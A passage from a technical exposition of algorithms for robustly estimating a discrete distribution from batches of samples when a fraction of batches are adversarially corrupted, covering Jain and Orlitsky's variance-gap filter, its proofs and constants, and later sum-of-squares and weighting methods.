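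The median condition follows from Jain and Orlitsky's bound, given in the opening section, on how many honest batches can miss p(S) by a given amount. With at least 72k honest batches, at most a sixth of them miss p(S) by √(ln 6/n) or more, and this holds for all S simultaneously. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of all batches do. Even if every corrupted batch does, the total fraction of batches that miss by that much is at most (1−β)/6 + β, which is no more than one half for β up to 0.4, the limit in Jain and Orlitsky's theorem.

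The stability condition takes more work. Let M be the number of honest batches, and consider one subset before any deletion. The average of the honest estimates is an average of Mn independent 0-or-1 outcomes, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[ |average − p(S)| ≥ ε√(ln(e/ε)/n) ] ≤ 2 exp(−2Mε² ln(e/ε)).

The batch size n cancels because the permitted deviation and the sampling error both shrink like 1/√n. If M is at least k/(ε² ln(e/ε)), the right-hand side is at most 2e^(−2k). Adding up the failure probabilities of all 2^k subsets (a union bound), as in Canonne's proof for honest data, then gives a total below 2e^(−k).

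Next, let someone delete a group of at most εM honest batches. This changes the sum of the deviations x_b(S) − p(S) by the group's own total deviation. For one fixed group, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that this total exceeds εM√(ln(e/ε)/n) by

2 exp(−2εM ln(e/ε)).

There are fewer than exp(1.5εM ln(e/ε)) such groups. A union bound over them gives a failure probability of at most 2 exp(−½εM ln(e/ε)), which is below 2e^(−2k) for the same M and ε up to 1/4. A second union bound covers all the subsets. Adding the error of the full average to that of the deleted group, and dividing by the number of batches left, gives a deviation of at most 3ε√(ln(e/ε)/n) for every subset and every deleted group at once. Setting ε = β/6 gives the required (β/2)L.

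The proof of the variance bound is similar but uses squared deviations. Squares have heavier tails, so Bernstein's inequality replaces Hoeffding's, and the bound on a deleted group's total contains ln(e/ε) instead of √ln(e/ε). The honest-score condition uses the same tools. Since the median is within L of p(S), an honest batch can score above zero only if it is at least 2L from p(S). For any subset S, at most a fraction β/40 of the honest batches are that far away, and their scores add up to less than κ.

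The bounds on deleted groups and on the honest score need only order k/(β log(1/β)) batches. The factor 1/β² comes from the bounds on the mean and variance of all the honest batches together. The variance bound needs order k/(β² log²(1/β)) batches and the bound on the mean needs more, so the mean sets the total. The main expense is therefore ordinary sampling error. Pooling m honest batches gives an error of order √(k/(nm)), which falls to β√(log(1/β)/n) once m reaches order

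k/(β² log(1/β)).

An estimator given only honest batches would need the same number, up to a constant factor, to reach the same accuracy. With k = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the formula gives about 43,000 batches, but the proof's constants raise this to roughly 700,000 honest batches.

Jain and Orlitsky's requirement, unlike Qiao and Valiant's, has no term in n, because they need only the mean, the variance and a bound on the tails, which do not become harder to learn as n grows.

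If there are too few batches for the true β, the algorithm can be run with a larger value, β*, chosen so that m is of order k/(β*² log(1/β*)). The error is then of order √(k/(nm)), the usual sampling error. So as long as m is well above k, the guarantee is, up to a constant, the larger of √(k/(nm)) and β√(log(1/β)/n).

Jain and Orlitsky's conditions fail with probability at most of order e^(−k), a bound that is negligible for a large alphabet but not for a small one. For the stability condition, the bound is 6e^(−k), which is 0.81 for two symbols. Kamath and colleagues allow any failure probability δ, using on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/(β² log(1/β)) batches.

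Their proof is also shorter. It bounds the squared deviations of every group containing a share β of the honest batches, and then obtains the bound on the group's total deviation from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The group's squared deviations, divided by M, add up to order β log(1/β)/n. Its total deviation, divided by M, is therefore at most of order

√(β · β log(1/β)/n) = β√(log(1/β)/n).

The factor k in all these counts comes from the logarithm of the number of subsets. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* shows that, for a fixed finite family of subsets, the number of batches needed grows with the logarithm of the family's size. That logarithm is 693 for all subsets of 1,000 symbols and 6.9 for a fixed list of 1,000 subsets.

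### Where the factor √log(1/β) comes from

The logarithm in the proof comes from counting groups of batches. Suppose we want to show that no group of εM honest batches has a total deviation above cεM/√n, for some c. Hoeffding's inequality gives each group a failure probability of about exp(−2c²εM), but there are roughly exp(εM ln(1/ε)) groups, so the union bound works only if c² grows in proportion to ln(1/ε).

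The honest batches with the most samples in S really do deviate as much as the counting allows, as in the resilience argument. If the estimates are roughly normal, the top tenth are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top hundredth 2.67 and the top thousandth 3.37. For small ε, the average distance for the top share ε grows like √(2 ln(1/ε)). In the example with n = 100, deleting the top tenth of the honest batches lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.490, while deleting a random tenth of a large collection barely changes it. Chen and colleagues (2020) state their condition in this form, allowing the mean of any share β of the honest batches to deviate by order √(log(1/β)/n).

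The factor would be much larger without sub-Gaussian tails. If we knew only the estimates' variance, the top tenth could average 3 standard deviations above the mean, the top hundredth 10, and the top thousandth 32. Deleting a share β could then shift the average by order √(β/n) instead of β√(log(1/β)/n).

An adversary that overwrites honest batches can exploit these tails. Suppose it takes the tenth of the batches with the most samples in S, where the average fraction in S is 0.588, and replaces them with mirror images that average 0.412. The pooled estimate falls from 0.5 to about 0.482, although every batch still lies within the range that honest batches cover. A rule based on distance from the median cannot distinguish the forged batches from the honest ones in the same range. Fitting the whole histogram, as Qiao and Valiant do, can limit the damage because a histogram with no upper tail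 and a doubled lower tail does not match a binomial distribution.

An adversary that can only add batches gains the same factor by placing them at a distance of 3L from the median, where they still score zero and move the pooled estimate by about 3βL. Lowering the cutoff well below order L would not solve this, because the most extreme honest batches would then get nonzero scores.

### From a low score to a small error

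Jain and Orlitsky's main lemma converts a bound on the score into a bound on the error. Suppose that the three conditions hold and that an estimator has kept a collection containing at least a share 1 − β/6 of the honest batches. Let the collection's highest score on any subset be tκ, or t times the honest allowance. Then its pooled estimate is within L1 distance

(10 + 3√t)·β√(ln(6e/β)/n)

of p. In total variation distance the bound is half of this, (5 + 1.5√t)βL.

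The proof takes one subset S and splits the pooled estimate's error into the contributions of the honest and corrupted batches in the collection. The stability condition limits the honest contribution to (β/2)L. For the corrupted batches, the proof first bounds the sum of their squared distances from p(S), in two groups:

- Corrupted batches with a score of zero lie within 3L of the median, and the median lies within L of p(S). Each is therefore within 4L of p(S). There are at most βm of them, so their squared distances add up to at most 16βmL², or 16κ.
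- Corrupted batches with a positive score have squared distances from the median that add up to at most tκ. Measuring from p(S) instead of the median adds at most (1 + 2√t)κ.

Together, the squared distances come to at most (t + 17 + 2√t)κ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the distances themselves by the square root of the number of corrupted batches times the sum of their squared distances:

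√(βm · (t + 17 + 2√t)·βmL²) = βmL·√(t + 17 + 2√t).

If all the corrupted batches remain, which is the worst case, the collection contains at least 0.96m batches. Dividing by this number and adding the honest contribution gives an error on S of at most

(½ + √(t + 17 + 2√t)/0.96)·βL ≤ (5 + √(2.1t))·βL.

The same bound holds for every S, so it also bounds the total variation distance. Doubling it and rounding up gives the L1 form.

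If all βm corrupted batches are at distance d, they shift the estimate by βd and their total score is βmd². Setting this score equal to tβmL² gives d = √t·L, so the shift is β√t·L, which matches the √t in the lemma. An adversary with a fixed total score shifts the estimate most by spreading that score evenly across all the corrupted batches. For example, with m = 10,000, β = 0.1 and a total score of 40, 1,000 batches at distance 0.2 shift the estimate by 0.02, whereas 160 batches at distance 0.5 shift it by only 0.008.

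For the same m and β, with n = 10,000 and p(S) = 0.5, the honest allowance κ is 0.51. The table compares the shift on S with the lemma's limit when every corrupted batch reports the same value and the estimator keeps all batches.

| Corrupted batches report | Total score | t | Shift on S | Lemma's limit (total variation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 0.7 | about 40 | about 80 | 0.02 | 0.041 |
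| 1.0 | about 250 | about 490 | 0.05 | 0.086 |

The lemma's limit is about twice the actual shift in each row. Batches reporting 0.55 score zero even though they are ten standard deviations of an honest batch away from the true value. The shift they cause is about fourteen times Qiao and Valiant's lower bound for this n, so the score allows considerably more shift than is unavoidable.

Jain and Orlitsky state that when the honest sources vary (η > 0), the same argument works with adjusted parameters and an extra error of order η.

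When the three conditions hold, the honest batches by themselves have t ≤ 1, so a collection of batches with a low score always exists. Any algorithm that reduces the score to a constant multiple of κ on every subset, while removing at most a fraction β/6 of the honest batches, achieves an error of order β√(log(1/β)/n). Deleting a batch never raises the score, because the median is always computed over the original m batches. The remaining difficulty is to find a subset with a high score quickly, without checking all 2^k subsets.

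## Finding corrupted batches by comparing two variance estimates

If many batches give estimates of a subset's mass that are far from the median, the estimates vary more than honest sampling would explain. Jain and Orlitsky therefore look for subsets where the variance is too high. The threshold is hard to set because honest batches vary by different amounts on different subsets.

### Why the largest variance misleads

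Looking for the largest variance works for some kinds of data. Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the case where honest points are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction. If the variance in some direction is well above 1, corrupted points must be causing the excess. An algorithm can find the direction with the largest variance, remove or downweight the points responsible, and repeat. Researchers call such an algorithm a filter.

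Batches of symbols lack this uniform baseline, because the variance of S's frequency in an honest batch, p(S)(1−p(S))/n, depends on the unknown p. With n = 100, it is 0.0025 when p(S) = 0.5 and only about 0.0002 when p(S) = 0.02.

Suppose an adversary controls a tenth of the batches and attacks a set of mass 0.02 by making its frequency 0.10 in every corrupted batch. The pooled estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.028, 40 percent above the true mass. The variance of the estimates across batches rises almost fourfold, to 0.00075. But an untouched set of mass 0.5 has a variance of 0.0025, more than three times as large. An algorithm that looks for the largest variance would pick the untouched set and miss the attack.

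Comparing each variance with 1/(4n), the largest variance honest batches can have on any subset, doesn't help either. The variance on the attacked rare set stays far below that ceiling, which is 0.0025 when n = 100. Kamath and colleagues point out that a method using only this ceiling has an error of order √(β/n). If the honest variance on a rare set is close to zero, corrupted batches can add nearly 1/(4n) of variance before reaching the ceiling, which is enough to shift the pooled estimate by about ½√(β/n). With β = 0.001 and n = 100, that shift is 0.0016, while β/√n is 0.0001.

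### The variance gap

Jain and Orlitsky's solution is to compare each subset with its own baseline. Take any collection of m′ batches, let x_b(S) be batch b's estimate of p(S), and let q be the collection's pooled estimate. The observed variance of S is the spread of the estimates around their average:

(1/m′) Σ (x_b(S) − q(S))².

The predicted variance is the spread that honest batches would show if q were the true distribution:

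q(S)(1−q(S))/n.

The variance gap is the observed variance minus the predicted variance. If every batch is honest and there are enough of them, both approach p(S)(1−p(S))/n, so the gap is close to zero on every subset. The table gives the result for n = 100 and β = 0.1 when the honest batches behave exactly as expected.

| p(S) | Corrupted batches report | Pooled estimate | Observed variance | Predicted variance | Gap |
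|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.00075 | 0.00027 | 0.00048 |
| 0.5 | same as honest batches | 0.500 | 0.00250 | 0.00250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.520 | 0.00585 | 0.00250 | 0.00335 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.00248 | 0.00250 | −0.00002 |

The attacked rare set now stands out against the untouched common one. The observed variances come from a standard decomposition. When all corrupted batches report the same value p(S) + d, the observed variance is

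(1−β)·p(S)(1−p(S))/n + β(1−β)d².

The first term is the spread among the honest batches, and the second is the spread between the honest and corrupted groups. In the third row, the two terms are 0.00225 and 0.0036.

In the last row the gap is slightly negative. The corrupted batches all have the value 0.55, so they have no spread among themselves. This lowers the variance by a tenth of the honest variance, or 0.00025, and their distance from the honest batches adds back only 0.000225. The attack therefore goes undetected, but it moves the estimate by only 0.005.

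### Why corruption shows in the variance first

The comparison works because corrupted batches change the observed variance much more than the predicted variance. The predicted variance depends only on the pooled estimate, which moves by βd. Since r(1−r)/n changes by at most 1/n per unit change in r, the predicted variance moves by at most βd/n. The observed variance depends on squared distances and gains about βd², which is about nd times the largest possible change in the predicted variance. In the third row of the table, nd is 20. Even for corrupted batches only one honest standard deviation away, where d is about 1/(2√n), the ratio is about √n/2.

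Spreading the corrupted batches over different distances doesn't help the adversary. To shift the pooled estimate by δ, a share β of the batches must contribute at least δ²/β to the average squared distance from p(S), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Measuring distances from the pooled estimate instead of p(S) takes off δ². If the remaining honest batches have their expected mean and variance, then

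gap ≥ δ²(1/β − 1) − β/(4n) − |δ|/n.

The two subtracted terms account for the variance lost when corrupted batches replace honest ones and for the change in the prediction. With β = 0.1 and n = 100, a shift of 0.02 produces a gap of at least 0.0031. If the gap is zero or negative, the shift is at most 0.006.

This calculation assumes that the adversary has not chosen which honest batches remain, but an adversary that overwrites batches can choose. The mirror-image attack from the previous section moves the pooled estimate to about 0.482, but its replacements are exactly as far from 0.5 as the originals were. The observed variance around the pooled estimate therefore falls to 0.0022, while the predicted variance stays at 0.0025. The gap is negative even though the shift is 0.018, three times the limit just calculated.

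### Linking the gap to the corruption score

A large gap shows that a subset is under attack, but not which batches are responsible. If we deleted batches with probability proportional to their squared distance from the pooled estimate, almost half of the deletions would hit honest batches in the attack where corrupted batches report 0.7. There are nine times as many honest batches as corrupted ones, so together they account for 45 percent of the total squared distance.

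The corruption score avoids this by giving zero to batches near the median. It is too expensive to compute for all subsets, so Jain and Orlitsky use the gap to find a subset and the score to choose which batches to delete. This requires proof that the two agree. Suppose the three conditions on the honest batches hold, the collection of m′ batches still contains at least a share 1 − β/6 of the honest ones, and its score on S is tκ, where κ is the honest allowance. Then

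(0.5t − 8√t − 25)·κ/m′ ≤ gap ≤ (t + 4√t + 28)·κ/m′.

Jain and Orlitsky print this lemma without dividing by m′, so it compares the gap, an average over batches, with κ, a sum over batches. Jain (2023), in *Learning in the Presence of Adversaries*, repeats that form. Their proof bounds m′ times the gap, so the statement should include the division. The division also matters in practice. With n = m = 10,000 and β = 0.1, κ is 0.51, and the algorithm's stopping threshold of 75κ is 38. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so an algorithm that compared the gap with 38 would never delete anything.

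The proof begins with an exact identity. The sum of squared distances from the pooled estimate equals the sum of squared distances from p(S), minus m′(q(S) − p(S))². Jain and Orlitsky then bound each part in units of κ:

- The corrupted batches' squared distances from p(S) add up to between (t − 3 − 2√t)κ and (t + 17 + 2√t)κ. The previous section gave the argument for the upper limit.
- The honest batches' squared distances add up to their number times p(S)(1−p(S))/n, give or take 6κ, by the stability condition.
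- Replacing p(S) with q(S) in the predicted variance changes the total by at most m|q(S) − p(S)|/n. The bound on the pooled estimate's error makes this at most (5 + √(2.1t))κ.

Adding the upper limits gives the right-hand side of the lemma. The left-hand side must also account for the subtracted term m′(q(S) − p(S))², which can reduce t by almost half for β up to 0.4, so t has the coefficient 0.5 there.

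The next table applies the lemma to the three attacks on a set of mass 0.5 with n = m = 10,000 and β = 0.1. The last two columns give m′ times the gap in units of κ.

| Corrupted batches report | Score t | Actual value | Lemma's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 4 | −25 to 28 |
| 0.7 | about 80 | 71 | about −57 to 140 |
| 1.0 | about 490 | 442 | about 43 to 610 |

In these examples the gap tracks the score closely. The proof guarantees much less, since its lower bound is positive only when t exceeds about 350. This loose bound accounts for much of the large constant in the final theorem.

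### Searching all subsets at once

To avoid checking the subsets one by one, Jain and Orlitsky put all their gaps into one k-by-k matrix. The observed covariance matrix has as its entry for symbols i and j the average over batches of

(x_b(i) − q(i))(x_b(j) − q(j)).

The predicted covariance matrix is the one that uncorrupted batches would have if q were the true distribution. Its diagonal entries are q(i)(1−q(i))/n and its other entries are −q(i)q(j)/n, which are negative because a sample that equals one symbol cannot equal another. Let D be the observed matrix minus the predicted one. The gap of a subset S is the sum of the entries of D whose row and column both belong to S. This sum equals xᵀDx, where x is the vector with a 1 for each symbol in S and a 0 for every other symbol.

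For example, suppose there are four symbols, each with probability 0.25, and again n = 100 and β = 0.1. Every corrupted batch contains 35 copies each of symbols 1 and 2 and 15 each of symbols 3 and 4. Here is D in millionths.

| | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 | Symbol 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol 1 | 663.5 | 1013.5 | −838.5 | −838.5 |
| Symbol 2 | 1013.5 | 663.5 | −838.5 | −838.5 |
| Symbol 3 | −838.5 | −838.5 | 763.5 | 913.5 |
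| Symbol 4 | −838.5 | −838.5 | 913.5 | 763.5 |

The diagonal entries are the gaps for single symbols, and the largest is 0.00076. The set {1, 2} has a gap of 663.5 + 663.5 + 1013.5 + 1013.5 = 3354 millionths, or 0.00335, the same as in the attack where corrupted batches report 0.7. Most of that comes from the off-diagonal entries, which are large because the corrupted batches overuse the two symbols together. With 1,000 symbols, an adversary can spread the excess so thinly that no single symbol looks unusual. The matrix then has a million entries, which is still manageable.

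Finding the best subset means choosing a 0 or a 1 for each symbol so that xᵀDx is as large as possible in absolute value. Known approximation methods work with the signs +1 and −1, so Jain and Orlitsky change variables. They write x = (y + **1**)/2, where **1** is the vector of all ones and y has the entry +1 for symbols in S and −1 for the rest. Expanding the product gives

xᵀDx = ¼(yᵀDy + 2·**1**ᵀDy + **1**ᵀD**1**).

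The last two terms are zero because every row of D sums to zero, as in the example. Each batch's frequencies sum to 1, as do the pooled frequencies, so the deviations in each batch sum to zero. The rows of the predicted matrix also sum to zero. The gap is therefore exactly yᵀDy/4, and the best sign vector identifies the best subset. For the set {1, 2}, yᵀDy is 0.0134, which is four times the gap of 0.00335. A subset and its complement have opposite sign vectors and the same gap.

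### The relaxation and its rounding

Maximising this kind of expression over sign vectors is NP-hard in general, but Noga Alon and Assaf Naor showed in 2004 how to come within a constant factor of the maximum. They solve a slightly more general problem, maximising the sum of D(i, j)·y(i)·z(j) over all pairs of symbols, with one sign vector y for the rows and another, z, for the columns. They replace each sign with a unit vector in a high-dimensional space, and each product of signs with the inner product of the two vectors. The result is a semidefinite program (an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues), which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Its maximum is at least as large as the original maximum, because signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line.

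The algorithm then has to turn the vectors back into signs, a step known as rounding. The simplest way is to draw a random direction and give each vector the sign of its inner product with that direction. If two unit vectors have inner product c, the expected product of their signs is (2/π)·arcsin(c). Rounding therefore changes some products more than others, and because D has both positive and negative entries, these changes can cancel most of the total.

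Alon and Naor remove the distortion with Jean-Louis Krivine's technique for proving Grothendieck's inequality, which bounds how far a relaxation of this kind can exceed the true maximum. Before rounding, they replace the vectors with new ones, so that each inner product c becomes sin(0.881c). The arcsine then cancels the sine, and every expected product becomes 0.561 times the original inner product. The whole sum shrinks by the same factor, so the expected result is at least 0.56 of the maximum. A computer can repeat the random step and keep the best outcome. The constant 0.881 is ln(1+√2), the largest value for which the new vectors still have length 1.

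Jain and Orlitsky apply this guarantee to a single subset, taking the returned subset's gap to be at least 0.56 of the largest in absolute value. Alon and Naor's method, however, returns two sign vectors, and so two subsets, A and B. One further step turns these into one. A and B divide the alphabet into four parts: the symbols in both, in neither, only in A and only in B. Because the rows of D add up to zero, the sum for the two sign vectors equals

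2 × [gap(both) + gap(neither) − gap(only A) − gap(only B)].

The sum is at least 0.56 × 4 times the largest gap, so the four gaps in the bracket have a combined size of at least 1.12 times the largest. At least one of the four parts therefore has a gap of at least 0.28 times the largest, and an algorithm can compute all four and keep the best. This weaker factor would raise the constant in Jain and Orlitsky's final theorem from 100 to about 111. For a similar step in a different algorithm, Kamath and colleagues use Shmuel Friedland and Lek-Heng Lim's symmetric version of Grothendieck's inequality, which covers the case where the same vector appears on both sides.

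### The algorithm

The complete procedure takes the m batches and a value of β:

1. Start with the collection of all m batches.
2. Compute the collection's pooled estimate q, its observed and predicted covariance matrices, and their difference D.
3. Solve the semidefinite program and round its solution to obtain a subset S.
4. If m′ times the absolute gap of S is at most 75κ, stop and return q.
5. Otherwise, compute the median of all m original batches' estimates of p(S), and from it the corruption score on S of each batch in the collection.
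6. While the collection's total score on S is at least 20κ, pick one batch at random, with probability proportional to its score, and delete it.
7. Return to step 2.

When step 4 finds a gap above the threshold, the lemma's upper bound implies a score above 25κ, because t + 4√t + 28 is only 73 at t = 25. A negative gap never triggers a deletion, because 0.5t − 8√t − 25 is never less than −57, so m′ times the gap is at least −57κ.

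The random choice in step 6 protects honest batches. Under the third condition, their scores on any subset add up to at most κ, so while the total over all batches is at least 20κ, each deletion removes a corrupted batch with probability at least 0.95. Always deleting the highest-scoring batch would not give this protection, because an adversary could place its batches slightly closer to the median than the most extreme honest ones.

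At most βm batches are corrupted, so if the algorithm deletes more than 0.1βm honest batches, at least 0.1βm of them must be among its first 1.1βm deletions. The expected number of honest batches among those deletions is at most 0.055βm, so by a Chernoff bound the chance of reaching 0.1βm is exponentially small in βm. With m = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the algorithm deletes at most 100 of the 9,000 honest batches, except with that small probability. This is within the fraction β/6 that the stability condition allows, and the bound holds however many subsets the algorithm examines.

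The algorithm also finishes in fewer than n rounds for every allowed β. Each round lowers the score on S from at least 25κ to below 20κ, and no batch has a score above 1, so each round deletes at least 5κ batches. The algorithm deletes fewer than (7/6)βm batches in all, so it finishes within 7n/(30 ln(6e/β)) rounds, or 458 rounds for n = 10,000 and β = 0.1.

Suppose all 1,000 corrupted batches have frequency 1.0 on a set of mass 0.5, again with n = m = 10,000. The pooled estimate starts at 0.55. If the search returns this set, m′ times the gap is 225, far above the threshold of 38. The median is 0.5007, so each corrupted batch scores about 0.249. Honest batches within 0.068 of the median score zero, and since 0.068 is more than thirteen honest standard deviations, no honest batch is at risk of deletion. The algorithm deletes corrupted batches until the total score falls below 10.2, leaving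 40 of them and a pooled estimate of 0.502.

If the corrupted batches give 0.7 instead, m′ times the gap is only 36, so the algorithm stops immediately and leaves the estimate at 0.52.

### The guarantee and its limits

Jain and Orlitsky prove that if β is at most 0.4 and m is at least of order k/(β² log(1/β)), the algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with probability at least 1 − O(e^(−k)), returns an estimate within total variation distance

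50β√(ln(6e/β)/n)

of p. (They state the bound in L1 distance, with 100 in place of 50.) The error is thus of order β√(log(1/β)/n), within a factor of √log(1/β) of the lower bound for any method.

The constant 100 in the error bound follows from the algorithm's stopping condition. When the algorithm stops, m′ times the returned subset's gap is at most 75κ. The largest gap over all subsets can be greater by a factor of up to 1/0.56, so m′ times that gap is at most 134κ, which Jain and Orlitsky round up to 150κ. The lower half of the lemma then limits every subset's score to 900κ. The previous section's lemma, applied with t = 900, converts this limit into a bound on the L1 error with a factor of 10 + 3√t = 100.

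With fewer batches, the usual sampling error dominates, as explained in the previous section. The 2019 paper proved this only for m much larger than k, and Jain later proved it without that condition.

Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm is faster than Qiao and Valiant's estimator and handles a wider range of β, but the constants are similar. At β = 0.001, the new guarantee is 156β/√n, compared with Qiao and Valiant's 120β/√n. The new constant is too large for ordinary data. With β = 0.1, the theorem improves on pooling all the batches only if n is above about 12,700. With the same β and n = 100, the stopping threshold corresponds to a gap of 0.38, which no data can reach, so the algorithm with its proven constants would return the pooled estimate. For their simulations, Jain and Orlitsky instead chose the parameters by a small preliminary simulation. They limited the theorem to β up to 0.4 only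 so that they could compute definite constants, and they say the algorithm tolerates any β below one half.

The user has to supply β, which determines the score's cutoff, the honest allowance κ and both thresholds. It cannot be determined from the data, because corrupted batches can imitate honest ones exactly. If the value is too high, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. For example, if the true fraction is 0.01 and a cautious company enters 0.4, the guaranteed error is 28 times larger than it needs to be. If the value is too low, the proof no longer applies. More corrupted batches lead to more deletions, and up to one in twenty deletions may remove an honest batch, so the algorithm can delete more honest batches than the stability condition allows.

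The algorithm can keep corrupted batches and delete honest ones. In the example where corrupted batches report 0.55, all of them stay because they do little harm. The deletions are also randomized, so two runs on the same data can remove different batches. A phone company could use the method to estimate word frequencies, but a deletion would be weak grounds for banning a user's account.

Honest users can also create a gap between the two variances if their distributions differ. Suppose that n = 100 and that S has probability 0.45 for half of the phone users and 0.55 for the other half. The observed variance is then about 0.005, twice the predicted 0.0025. When η is positive, Jain and Orlitsky adjust their parameters to allow for such gaps, which changes the number of batches and the running time by at most a constant factor.

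## Later algorithms: gradual downweighting and sum-of-squares certificates

Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm finds one suspicious subset at a time and deletes batches at random. Three other algorithms, all from papers co-authored by Ankur Moitra, avoid one or both of these steps. The earliest appeared at the same time as Jain and Orlitsky's and takes a different approach, using higher moments.

### Bounding higher moments

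Chen and colleagues (2019) treat the frequencies in an honest batch as a draw from a multinomial distribution, which describes the counts when n samples fall into k categories. They estimate its mean, p, and measure the error in L1 distance.

The L1 distance between p and an estimate q is the largest value of v·(p − q) over all sign vectors v, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Each sign vector corresponds to a subset of symbols. In every such direction, an honest batch x has bounded moments, meaning that the average powers of its deviation from p are limited:

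E[(v·(x − p))^t] ≤ (8t/n)^(t/2)

for every even t up to n. For t = 2 this limits only the variance. Higher powers give more weight to large deviations, so they also limit the tails.

The algorithm searches for a group of (1−β)m batches whose t-th moments, measured around the group's own average q, satisfy this bound for every v. The honest batches form such a group, so the search has a solution. Any group that passes also limits what the corrupted batches in it can do. Suppose they make up a share β of the group and deviate from q by d on average in some direction. They then add at least βd^t to the average t-th power, so

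βd^t ≤ (8t/n)^(t/2), and therefore βd ≤ β^(1−1/t)·√(8t/n).

They contribute βd to the average, so the error is of order β^(1−1/t)·√(t/n). With β = 0.001 and n = 100, and ignoring constants, this is 0.0045 for t = 2, 0.0011 for t = 4 and 0.0007 for t = 8. When t is about ln(1/β), the factor β^(−1/t) is about e, and the error is of order β√(log(1/β)/n), the same as Jain and Orlitsky's.

Searching for the group directly is infeasible because it means solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which is NP-hard in general, and this system has an inequality for each of the 2^k sign vectors. Chen and colleagues replace the system with a semidefinite program, its sum-of-squares relaxation. The program finds a pseudo-expectation, which assigns a number to every low-degree polynomial in the unknowns as if averaging over solutions. A pseudo-expectation must be linear, give squares nonnegative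 values and satisfy the constraints, but it need not come from an actual distribution over solutions.

A pseudo-expectation satisfies every inequality that has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof from the constraints. The proof that q must be close to p uses little beyond the Cauchy–Schwarz and Hölder inequalities, which both have such proofs. The pseudo-expectation of q is therefore also close to p, and the algorithm returns it.

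To avoid listing 2^k inequalities, the program searches for one proof that covers them all. It treats the entries of v as unknowns with v(i)² = 1 and adds variables that encode a sum-of-squares proof of the moment bound. This works only if such a proof exists for honest data, and Chen and colleagues found one for multinomials. They compare a batch with an independent copy of itself. In direction v, the difference between the two is an average of n independent terms, each between −2 and 2 and symmetric around zero. When a moment of this average is expanded, any product containing an odd power of a term has mean zero, and counting the remaining products gives the bound.

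The method needs on the order of k^(2t) batches, because its proof requires the average of every product of t frequencies to be accurate to within about k^(−t). With k = 1,000 and t = 4, that is at least 10^24 batches. To reach the near-optimal error, t has to grow with log(1/β), and the number of batches and the running time are then polynomial in k^(log(1/β)). Such a bound is called quasi-polynomial because its exponent grows, though slowly, as β shrinks.

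For an arbitrary target, Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm is faster and needs far less data. The moment method is more flexible because its program can also include constraints on the target's shape.

### Reducing weights instead of deleting batches

The filter that Chen and colleagues published in 2020 uses the variance gap but removes batches gradually. Every batch starts with weight 1/m. In each round, the algorithm computes the weighted pooled estimate q and the matrix D, which is the weighted observed covariance minus the predicted covariance. It then solves a semidefinite program to find the matrix Σ that maximizes the absolute value of the sum of D(i, j)·Σ(i, j), among matrices with no negative eigenvalues and no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. These include, for every sign vector y, the matrix with entries y(i)y(j), for which the sum is four times the variance gap of the corresponding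 subset. If the maximum is below a threshold of order β log(1/β)/n, the algorithm stops and returns q.

Jain and Orlitsky would round Σ to a subset at this point, but the filter uses Σ itself to score the batches. The score of batch b is

τ_b = (x_b − q)ᵀ Σ (x_b − q).

Since Σ has no negative eigenvalues, it is a sum of terms uuᵀ for several directions u. The score therefore adds up the batch's squared deviations in all of these directions and is never negative. The filter then reduces each weight according to

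new w_b = (1 − τ_b/τ_max)·w_b,

where τ_max is the highest score of any batch that still has weight. The highest-scoring batch loses all its weight, and a batch with half that score loses half. At least one batch drops out in each round, so the algorithm finishes within m rounds, and it makes no random choices.

Under this rule, a group of batches loses total weight equal to the sum of w_b·τ_b over the group, divided by τ_max. Corrupted batches therefore lose more weight than honest ones exactly when their sum is larger. This is not guaranteed, because there are so many honest batches.

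Suppose β = 0.01, n = 100, and every corrupted batch has 90 of its 100 samples in a set of mass 0.5, eight standard deviations more than expected. If the filter scores batches on this set alone, the weighted scores total about 0.0025 for the honest batches and 0.0016 for the corrupted ones. Updating every batch would remove 0.016 of the total weight from the honest batches but only 0.010 from the corrupted ones.

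The proof avoids this by assuming that the update changes only the highest-scoring batches, which together hold a weight of about 2β. In the example, these are all the corrupted batches and the most extreme 1% of the honest ones. The corrupted batches still lose all their weight, 0.010 of the total, while the honest batches now lose about 0.0013. But the paper's pseudocode applies the update to every batch, and the proof does not cover that version.

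In general, the weighted scores of all batches sum to the predicted variance under Σ plus the gap. While the algorithm is running, the gap is larger than a big constant times β log(1/β)/n. The honest batches contribute little more than the predicted variance to the sum, so the corrupted batches must account for most of the gap.

It remains to show that most of the corrupted batches' total score lies in the top group. This group has weight 2β, and honest batches hold at least β of it. The average score of such a small share of the honest batches is at most of order log(1/β)/n, plus a small multiple of the gap. Batches outside the top group score no higher than the honest batches inside it, so the corrupted batches outside add at most order β log(1/β)/n. The total score of the honest batches inside the top group is at most of the same order. If the constant in the threshold is large enough,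 the corrupted batches in the top group have a larger total score than the honest ones there, and so lose more weight.

In every round, the honest batches lose less total weight than the corrupted ones. The corrupted batches started with total weight β, so the honest batches lose less than β over the whole run. When the algorithm stops, the gap is small and most of the honest weight remains. An argument like Jain and Orlitsky's then gives an error of order β√(log(1/β)/n).

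Skipping the rounding step makes the proof harder because the conditions on honest batches must hold for every candidate Σ, not just for the 2^k subsets. The theorem is stated for targets close to a piecewise polynomial. It also applies to an arbitrary target if we treat each symbol as its own piece, but then it requires on the order of k²/β² batches, up to logarithmic factors. The k² factor comes from the number of entries in Σ. Grothendieck's inequality should reduce the requirement to order k/β², because it extends a bound on all sign vectors to all matrices of inner products of unit vectors and loses only a constant factor.

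### One certificate for every subset

A filter produces its estimate through a long series of removals, each depending on the last. Kamath and colleagues (2026) replace this process with one system of polynomial constraints, designed so that every solution is close to p. The unknowns are:

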